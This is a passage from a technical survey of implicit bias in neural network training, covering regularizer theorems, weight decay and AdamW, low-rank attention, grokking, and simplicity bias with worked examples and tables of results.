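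All four training sets share the perfect fits (5, −1, s), so R must have the same value at all four endpoints. Rotating the inputs rotates the path, and scaling the answers scales it, so the equality extends to other directions and lengths. We can therefore take a small perpendicular step from any nonzero weights to slightly longer ones without changing R. Vardi and Shamir chain such steps to show that R is constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

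The theorem assumes gradient flow on squared error, with training that starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit. It doesn't contradict the margin results for homogeneous networks, which concern classification losses. The theorem also depends on the flat part of the ReLU. With an activation function that always increases, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point. Since that starting point is zero, the L2 norm describes the bias exactly.

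Even for the ReLU, the L2 norm approximates the implicit bias well. Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow never moves away from any perfect fit, so the final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest perfect fit. In the example with γ = 5, they are less than 0.1% longer. But a small difference in length can matter on unfamiliar inputs. For the input (0, 0, −10), the shortest fit outputs 0, while the trained neuron outputs between 2 and 2.2.

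Adding an output weight v after the neuron changes little. Gradient flow keeps the difference between ‖w‖² and v² constant, so training from near zero ends with ‖w‖ and v almost equal. Vardi and Shamir show that a function of the weights can express only this preference for balance. Their proof relies on an assumption about where training ends, which they supported with simulations but did not prove. The result limits what a general term for two-layer ReLU networks could be, because such a term would also have to cover networks with one hidden neuron. A term may still exist for special data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that two-layer ReLU networks reach the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm when the training inputs are orthogonal, under some assumptions about the initialization.

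### Generalization without a regularizer

A term could explain why a solution generalizes without picking out that exact solution. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* for convex problems, where SGD provably generalizes. With T training examples, the expected loss of SGD's averaged solution on new data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. The proof doesn't involve a hidden regularizer.

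To exclude trivial penalties, Dauber and colleagues require that a regularizer not be constant away from zero and that, if it penalizes a point, it also penalize nearby points. For every such regularizer fixed in advance, they construct a problem in which SGD ends at a solution with a higher penalty than another solution that fits the training data at least as well.

The basic construction has two weights and a loss whose minima form the half-line (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The loss is tilted near the origin, so the first steps of gradient descent increase both weights. The first weight has grown by the time the tilt disappears, and with very small steps the run ends at about (0.19, 1). With an untilted loss that has the same minima, it ends at (0, 1). Both points minimise both losses, so a regularizer that explains both runs must give them equal values. A strongly convex regularizer, such as the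 squared L2 norm, cannot do this without being lower somewhere between them.

They then allow the regularizer to depend on the distribution of the data, though not on the particular sample, and construct one distribution on which every regularizer fails in a weaker sense. For any such regularizer, the set of solutions that match or beat SGD's on both training loss and penalty is so varied that, for some convex problem, it contains solutions that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. Membership in this set therefore does not guarantee that a solution generalizes.

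This is a demanding standard, because the problem on which those solutions fail may differ from the one SGD was solving. The constructions are also artificial, and in the distribution-dependent ones the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples. They show that an algorithm can generalize without a regularizer that explains why it does, but they don't establish whether this is true of ordinary neural networks.

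### When a term exists

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a condition that guarantees the bias can be written as an added term. They study models that are linear in effective weights w, which are computed from the parameters that training adjusts. For instance, each effective weight might be the square of a trained parameter. Each effective weight has a direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. The parametrisation is commuting if following any two of these directions, one after the other, always leads to the same point in either order.

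If the parametrisation commutes and meets some regularity conditions, there is a convex function R such that gradient flow on the parameters obeys

d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w)

In a linear model, ∇L is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Since ∇R(w) starts at zero, it is also such a sum at the end of training. This is the condition for w to have the lowest R among the perfect fits. When training adjusts w directly, starting from zero, R is half the squared L2 norm, and the argument reduces to the one Zhang and colleagues gave. R depends on the parametrisation and the starting point but not on the data, so it is a term in the strict sense.

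Parametrisations commute when each effective weight has its own parameters. In matrix factorization, the weights share parameters, so the order of updates can matter. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the column (a, b) with its own transpose, so its entries are a², ab and b². The steepest increase in a² changes only a, while the steepest increase in ab changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the other. Starting from (a, b) = (1, 0), doubling a and then raising ab for a fixed time can give (2.5, 1.5), while the reverse order, with the same fixed time, gives (2.5, 0.75).

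Li and colleagues prove that, for factorizations like this, no R satisfies the equation above for every starting point and every loss. Their proof allows the loss to change during training, so it does not show that every ordinary run lacks such an R. For example, the relevant directions do commute if the known entries all lie on the diagonal. There is also a gap between the condition they prove sufficient and the weaker one they prove necessary.

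### Kernel and rich regimes

Even when a term exists, it can depend on the size of the initial weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, calculated this dependence for a model in which each effective weight is βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and every parameter starts at the same value α. Gradient flow that fits the data perfectly minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

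For small z, q is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the L2 norm. For large z, q grows almost in proportion to |z|, so a very small α gives the L1 norm. The earlier example with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5 shows the transition.

| α | Effective weights | Output for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 5.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 4.81 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.89 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.54 |

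The optimizer, the data and the functions the model can represent are the same in every row. The results differ because a parameter's gradient is proportional to the parameter's size. When both effective weights start very small, the one with the larger input grows much faster and finishes fitting the data while the other is still close to zero.

The large-α end is an example of the kernel regime, where the parameters move so little relative to their size that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Training ends at the perfect fit nearest the starting point, and the architecture and initial weights determine how that distance is measured. Chizat and colleagues showed that many homogeneous networks enter this regime as the initial scale grows, so the bias of a nonlinear network can also be written as an added term in this limit. In the rich regime, which small initial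 weights produce, the features change during training.

The regime can determine whether a network generalizes. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the answer. Up to constant factors, the L1 solution needs about 5 × log(1,000), or 35, examples to generalize, while the L2 solution needs about 1,000. Woodworth and colleagues argue that the rich regime is more relevant to the success of deep learning. But their guarantee for reaching the L1 limit requires an initial scale that shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs, which may be impractical in experiments.

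Later work found a term for some networks that do not commute. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, start the second layer at zero and give the first layer orthogonal rows whose squared length is 2γ. Gradient flow then minimises

½‖W₁‖² + ½‖W₂‖² − γ log det(W₁W₁ᵀ)

among the perfect fits. The whole network computes the same function whatever the value of γ, but its hidden layer differs. For a single output whose effective weights have length 1, the first layer's largest singular value is 1.005 and the others are 0.14 when γ = 0.01. When γ = 10, all of them are about 4.5. This result doesn't conflict with Razin and Cohen's, because it requires a special start and training examples that specify every output, whereas matrix completion leaves some out.

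### Predicting without a term

A bias that cannot be written as an added term still follows from the starting weights, the data and the optimizer, so we can simulate it. In the ReLU example, someone who knows γ can find s by solving the gradient flow equations. The central flow of Cohen and colleagues lets us do the same for whole networks. But we have to repeat the simulation for each new training set, while a term such as the L2 norm applies to all of them.

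A tendency is a more general but less exact description of a bias. Razin and Cohen propose that a tendency toward low rank describes matrix factorization better than any norm does, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) keeps this interpretation. Aladrah and colleagues observed the tendency when they trained a factorized model with SGD on 20% of the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 2. The model could represent any rank, but only two singular values grew substantially. Razin and Cohen also found the tendency in experiments with tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a type of nonlinear network.

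Finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, so gradient descent can't be expected to find it every time. At most, it searches for low rank near its path. In the matrix with one missing entry x, given this tendency toward low rank, we would correctly expect x to grow when the determinant starts positive, whereas minimizing the nuclear norm would wrongly give x = 0. We can't tell from the tendency alone what value x will have when training stops.

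## Weight decay and what it selects for

Under some optimizers, weight decay doesn't correspond to any fixed term in the objective, even though designers add it explicitly and choose its strength λ. Where it does correspond to one, its main effect is often something other than favoring small weights.

### The L2 penalty and AdamW

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The gradient of this term is λw, so a gradient descent step becomes

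w(next) = w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent under plain gradient descent and SGD because both shrink all the weights by the fraction ηλ at each step and otherwise leave the update unchanged.

Adam breaks this equivalence because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. Suppose λ is 0.01 and two weights both equal 1, but the first has fluctuating gradients of typical size 10 and the second has gradients of typical size 0.1. The penalty's gradient is 0.01 for both weights. Adam shrinks it to 0.001 for the first and raises it to about 0.1 for the second, so weights with large gradients hardly decay.

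In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW, which applies Adam's per-weight division only to the gradient of the loss and shrinks all weights by the same fraction. On two datasets of small images, its relative test error was about 15% lower than that of Adam with an L2 penalty. They proved that no L2 coefficient makes the two methods equivalent when the optimizer scales the gradient differently for different weights. If Adam divided by a fixed number sᵢ for each weight, AdamW's decay would match a penalty of (λ/2)Σsᵢwᵢ². But Adam recalculates these numbers at every step, so the matching penalty changes during training and depends on the path the weights take. The fixed limit derived earlier for the largest weight describes only the possible end points of training.

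### Decay before a normalisation step

Many networks contain normalisation steps. Batch normalisation, for example, takes the sums a neuron computes for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the sums for three examples are 3, 5 and 7, the results are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the neuron's weights changes the sums to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, but the results stay the same.

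Shrinking such weights therefore cannot change the network's function, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. An L2 penalty on these weights cannot favor one function over another, because shrinking them can bring the penalty as close to zero as we like without changing what the network computes.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the L2 penalty has no regularizing effect when combined with normalization and instead acts on the effective learning rate. Because the loss doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, a vector half as long has a gradient twice as large. At the same learning rate η, the step is then twice as long and turns the shorter vector about four times as far. The effective learning rate is thus proportional to η/‖w‖². The gradient is also perpendicular to the weights, so every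 step makes them longer and lowers the effective rate unless decay counteracts the growth.

In the experiments of *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), weight decay kept the effective learning rate roughly constant within each stage of training, whereas without it the rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs. This difference explained nearly all of the improvement in generalization, because a higher effective rate makes the gradients noisier and the noise acts as a regularizer. In these networks, weight decay therefore works by strengthening an implicit bias, although it looks like a preference for small weights.

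If decay acts through the learning rate, its strength should follow the learning rate schedule. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that making λ proportional to the current learning rate kept weight norms steadier and improved performance with a variant of the Scion optimizer.

### Image classifiers and language models

Most networks are at least partly sensitive to the scale of their weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that decay still works mainly through its effect on the training process. They trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers, with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value. Some runs ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, so the objective doesn't distinguish them even when it includes the L2 penalty.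 Their test errors still differed, and only large initial learning rates gave the best results.

Their explanation is that decay stops the growth of the weights that would otherwise drive the cross-entropy towards zero. The loss levels off and the examples keep producing gradients, which keeps SGD noisy. They conjecture that the average function along the path is a stationary point of

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

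where J is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and σ is the strength of the noise. Both η and λ influence σ, so weight decay helps to set the strength of a hidden term. Runs with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and similar values of ‖J‖, as the conjecture predicts. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures, the best product was about 0.005. Larger products kept reducing ‖J‖ but made the test error worse. The conjecture also failed in one respect: when they lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the networks showed the opposite relation between initial learning rate and ‖J‖.

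Language models usually see each piece of text about once, so they have little chance to memorise it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found almost no gap between its loss on training text and on new text, even without weight decay. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. They then trained a model without decay, using a learning rate schedule that matched the effective learning rate (η/‖w‖ for Adam, rather than η/‖w‖²) of a run with decay. The two runs' loss curves coincided throughout training.

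The match required 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for language models, the run without decay diverged. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude from these results that weight decay is seldom useful as an explicit regularizer. Their models were small. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from decay in models with a billion weights trained on one pass through 96 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and those models learned faster without it.

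Weight decay also affects how readily a model learns new tasks, and models with similar pretraining loss can differ in this ability. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with different decay strengths and then trained them further on specific tasks. For one model with a billion weights, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the pretraining loss on new text, from 2.609 to 2.621. But after further training on reasoning tasks, the model with stronger decay performed noticeably better. The pattern held across model families and sizes up to 4 billion weights.

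### Low-rank weight matrices

An L2 penalty has a different effect when a network multiplies two weight matrices. This happens in attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. An attention layer's query and key matrices affect the layer's output only through their product.

The effect appears even with single numbers. If ab must equal 4, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is lowest at a = b = 2, where it equals 4. If ab must equal 9, the lowest penalty is 9. The penalty on the factors therefore acts as a penalty on the absolute value of the product, not on its square. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove a matrix version of this in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Every local minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty on the factors is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, among the matrices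 the factors can represent.

An L2 penalty on the two factors of a matrix product acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, which sets small singular values to zero. For example, the best unpenalized fit of a two-layer linear network with suitably scaled inputs might have singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With λ = 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from each, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the network used one matrix instead of a product, the same L2 penalty would divide each value by 1.4 and remove none of them. Razin and Cohen showed that without weight decay, the nuclear norm is not the hidden term in matrix factorization.

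AdamW does not apply an exact L2 penalty, and Kobayashi and colleagues need simplifying assumptions to cover it. In their experiments with 125-million-weight transformers, stronger decay in the attention layers did lower the rank of the products, but it had little effect on performance. With decay of 0.25 in the other layers, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.63 to 11.52. Raising it further to 0.25 worsened perplexity slightly to 11.58.

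Han and colleagues found a weaker effect in models with a billion weights. Weight decay at the common setting of λ = 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank. At λ = 1, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, but a second product in the same layers stayed close to full rank. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not whether it would matter at ordinary settings.

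Decay can also lower the rank of a single matrix. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a gradient of rank 1, and decay makes the older contributions fade. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts lower rank for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay. In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove that the weight matrices of ReLU networks are approximately rank 2 after sufficient training with SGD and decay. Language models are trained with other optimizers and for about one pass through their data, so the theorem does not imply that their matrices will have such low rank.

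### Grokking and circuit efficiency

A network groks when it first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to generalize. Power and colleagues discovered this in small networks that learned arithmetic. In a standard version of the task, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon gets all the training pairs right, while failing on the rest. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises to nearly 100%.

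The two-weight network from the opening example can show a similar delay. Without decay, gradient descent from (0, 5) ended at (2, 6), which outputs 6 for the new input (0, 1). Suppose the true weights are (4, 2), so the correct output for that input is 2. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.05, the error on the training example shrinks by about a fifth at each step. The difference between (2, 6) and (4, 2) has no effect on the training output, so only decay reduces it, by 0.1% per step. The network fits its example within a few dozen steps but takes thousands to get the new input right.

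*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives exact laws for this process in linear models. When decay is weak, the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum coefficient. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained with AdamW on modular addition and multiplication together. They grokked addition after about 16,000 steps at λ = 0.5, 45,000 at 0.2 and 98,000 at 0.1. Without decay they never grokked.

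This explains the delay but not why decay favours a general rule over memorised answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores for the possible answers. Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss further, but they usually require larger weights, which decay penalises. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm. When a memorising and a generalising circuit both fit the data, training can improve the penalised objective by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. In their account, the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly, which causes the delay.

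Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for each additional example, whereas a generalizing circuit already handles new examples. There should therefore be a critical size below which memorizing is more efficient and above which generalizing is. The same weight decay applies to both circuits, so its exact strength should not affect the critical size.

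Varma and colleagues tested the argument on one-layer transformers, mostly with addition modulo 113. They obtained purely memorizing networks by training on random labels, and generalizing ones by training on large datasets. To produce logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing ones needed the same norm regardless of dataset size. Efficiency also varied widely between random seeds.

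They then predicted "ungrokking". If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset below the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient. The network should then lose the general rule, even though it already answers every remaining example correctly. To test this, they trained networks on all pairs until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued training on subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy stayed high for large subsets and fell sharply to almost zero below a threshold. The threshold was nearly the same for every decay strength they tried, and results on other tasks were similar. This strongly supports their explanation, because networks usually forget after training on new examples, and the subsets contained only examples the networks had already seen.

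The evidence for "semi-grokking" is weaker. Under the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size could end up with a mixture of the two circuits and only middling test accuracy, or with just one of the circuits. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one example reached 83% accuracy. They suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

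Besides the objective and weight decay, the predictions relied on the assumption that circuits fall into two groups with nothing in between. They also relied on earlier research that had found the generalizing algorithm by examining trained networks. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many kinds of circuit with a wide range of efficiencies, so the same reasoning would give less definite predictions for language models.

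### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues also observed grokking without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their own explanation. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias may favour the same circuits that weight decay does. The margin results for homogeneous networks make this plausible, because maximising the margin at a fixed weight norm means giving the correct answer the largest lead that norm allows.

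In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain why this bias often fails to produce grokking. After a network fits its training data, its updates mainly scale up the logits without changing its answers. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is 17 higher, the other's exponential is only e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, times as large. Adding a number that small to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. Learning can then stop before the network has found the general rule.

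Their interventions support this account. More precise arithmetic in the softmax delayed the failure and allowed test accuracy to rise further. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits produced grokking without any regularizer on three common tasks, while the weight norm rose substantially. Networks trained with an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient pointing along the weights generalized without the usual delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay causes grokking mainly by preventing this scaling and the numerical errors that follow.

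Their results show that a falling weight norm is not necessary for grokking, but they do not refute the circuit efficiency explanation. If the optimizer can't scale up the weights, it has to lower the loss by changing their direction, and an efficient circuit still gives larger logits at a given norm. The numerical account also does not by itself predict that a network will ungrok below a critical dataset size.

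Later experiments distinguish decay's effect on learning a general rule from its effect on keeping one. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which trained networks with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without decay, 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed decay after a network had grokked a bracket-matching task, and accuracy fell by only 0.009. The paper concludes that decay does not drive generalization, but removing decay after grokking can't show whether it helped the network grok. Decay may still help a network keep the rule over longer training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay grokked while its weight norm kept rising, then lost its ability to generalize. With λ = 0.01, its test accuracy remained stable.

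## Simplicity bias

Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for two claims about neural networks. The first is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so even a random search would tend to find a simple function. The second is that gradient descent learns simple patterns in the data before complex ones, and sometimes never learns the complex ones. The second claim attributes the preference for simplicity to training, but if only the first is true, the preference comes from the architecture and would survive a change of optimizer.

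### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function they compute. Some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. For example, a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Its four possible inputs allow 16 possible functions. If we draw w₁, w₂ and c from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron gives the same output for every input 55% of the time. It computes "both inputs are 1" only 1.5% of the time, and it never computes "exactly one input is 1", because no choice of weights produces that function.

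Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. This is the architectural prior expressed as a number. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general bound to it:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. No procedure can calculate this length in general, so researchers approximate it, often by measuring how well a compression algorithm shortens the list of the function's outputs. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the highest possible probability by a factor of 1,024.

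The bound follows from a coding argument. Someone who has a description of the network and the distribution of its random weights can work out which functions are most probable and give those the shortest codes. A function with probability 1/1,024 then needs a code of about 10 bits. Together, the code and the description specify the function, so a probable function cannot have a high Kolmogorov complexity. The argument works only if the description is short compared with the complexity of the functions, which is usually true because a few lines of code can define an architecture.

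The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function with a short description can still be improbable, as "exactly one input is 1" is for the single neuron. The bound also holds if every function is equally probable, so it does not prove that a network has any bias.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how often a network with random weights computes each possible function. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. In samples of up to ten billion random weight settings, the r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r). The most common one therefore made up about 1% of the sample, whereas the average probability over all functions is about 3 × 10^(−39). All the common functions had low complexity,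 and drawing the weights from a different distribution changed little. A convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images showed a similar pattern.

A preference for simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex target functions, its error on new inputs rose. They argue that networks generalize well in practice because real problems tend to have structure.

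### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The architectural prior matters for a trained network only if training preserves it. If we trained a network by drawing random weights until it fit every example, we would find each function that fits with probability proportional to P(f). This is Bayesian sampling, in which the data only rule functions out. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would sample weights in a closely related way if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. Real SGD noise meets neither condition, so only experiments can show how close SGD is to Bayesian sampling.

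Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training with Bayesian sampling. They trained a fully connected network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped as soon as it classified all 10,000 training examples correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new digits and treated each pattern of answers as a separate function, which gives about 10^30 possibilities. They repeated the training a million times from different starting weights. Bayesian sampling would mean drawing random networks until one fits all 10,000 examples, which would take far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

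SGD misclassified 1.88% of the new digits on average, and the sampling method 1.61%. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the outcomes for both methods. Other optimizers, including Adam, gave similar results, as did convolutional networks and a network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer has a smaller effect.

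Those smaller differences can still matter when predicting a particular network's behavior. Mingard and colleagues also replaced SGD with a model of gradient descent in the kernel regime, which assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, close to that of the other two methods. But the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, so two methods with almost the same accuracy can often make different mistakes. Two networks that agree on all 100 digits may also disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which the experiment did not test.

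### Changing the strength of the bias

The sampling experiments show that simple functions are common and that networks generalize, but not that one causes the other. Testing this requires changing the bias while keeping the task the same. This is difficult with ReLU networks, whose bias barely depends on the size of the initial weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Larger initial weights weaken these networks' preference for simple functions.

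They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input task and tested them on the other 64. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 did much worse on simple targets than networks with a standard deviation of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The bias failed because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.2K). A level 100 bits higher is then about a million times as probable, and most of the functions that fit the data are complex.

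Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that a variant of SGD would find, without simulating the optimizer. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, this is about 0.1%. They multiplied this probability by the prior probability of each level of complexity. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for several target functions and training set sizes. However, the calculation requires the correct answers for all inputs, including those outside the training set, so it explains why training ends where it does but cannot forecast a network's behavior when those answers are unknown.

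The evidence from larger data sets is less direct because the networks were too big for the full calculation. On handwritten digits and CIFAR10, larger initial weights also made tanh networks generalize worse. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may have useful biases too, and suspect that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, showed that a preference for simplicity is not inherent in neural networks. They examined untrained networks with random weights and measured complexity in several ways, including how fast the output varies with the input and how well it compresses. ReLU networks produced simple functions across a wide range of depths and weight sizes. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, larger weights or more layers could produce complex functions. Skip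 connections and layer normalization favored simple ones. In a 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues used an automatic search to find activation functions suited to particular tasks. For images, the search found functions close to ReLU. For some other tasks, including tabular data and the arithmetic tasks used to study grokking, activation functions that favored more complex functions worked better. Designers can therefore choose how strongly a network prefers simple functions, although most do so by adopting a standard activation function.

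### Fitting data without gradient descent

If simple functions take up most of the weight space that fits the data, a search that ignores gradients should generalize almost as well as SGD. The idea that training finds solutions that generalize because they occupy more volume is called the volume hypothesis. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) with several gradient-free optimizers. One of them, "guess and check", draws random weights until a network fits every training example. With few training examples, the gradient-free methods were about as accurate on new data as SGD.

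According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the hypothesis can explain why training on 40,000 correctly labelled CIFAR10 pictures never ends at the useless weights that result from adding 10,000 mislabelled ones. Earlier experiments found that these "poisoned" solutions occupy much less volume in weight space than good ones. The paper adds that good solutions need not be large individually, as long as there are many of them.

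Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem in the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. A network with such large weights has almost no loss as soon as it classifies every example correctly, so its gradients vanish and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7:

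| Method | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from large initial weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Smaller weights would not have helped guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class gets the higher score. SGD with standard weights therefore finds solutions that are rare among all the weights that fit. Peleg and Hein also found that wider layers improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Extra layers harmed both methods about equally, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm. Depth does not always hurt, since random guessing provably improves with depth in matrix factorization.

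These experiments used at most 32 training examples because random guessing soon becomes impractical. Guessing 16 coin tosses correctly takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and guessing 32 takes about four billion. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 examples by estimating how common networks are at each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations it has already visited often. The amount of avoidance needed to visit all combinations equally indicates how many weight settings produce each one. Some runs took over three weeks.

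The following results are for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Data | Training examples | Accuracy of typical random fit | Accuracy of gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
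| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who studied larger training sets with a different sampling method. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, typical weights with a low training loss generalized at least as well as the ones SGD found, although in one example this was not true for wide networks.

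The trend in the table depends partly on how we measure the gap. Measured as a ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage on handwritten digits grew with more examples. With 30 examples, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The networks are small, and nobody has run the same calculation with ordinary weights.

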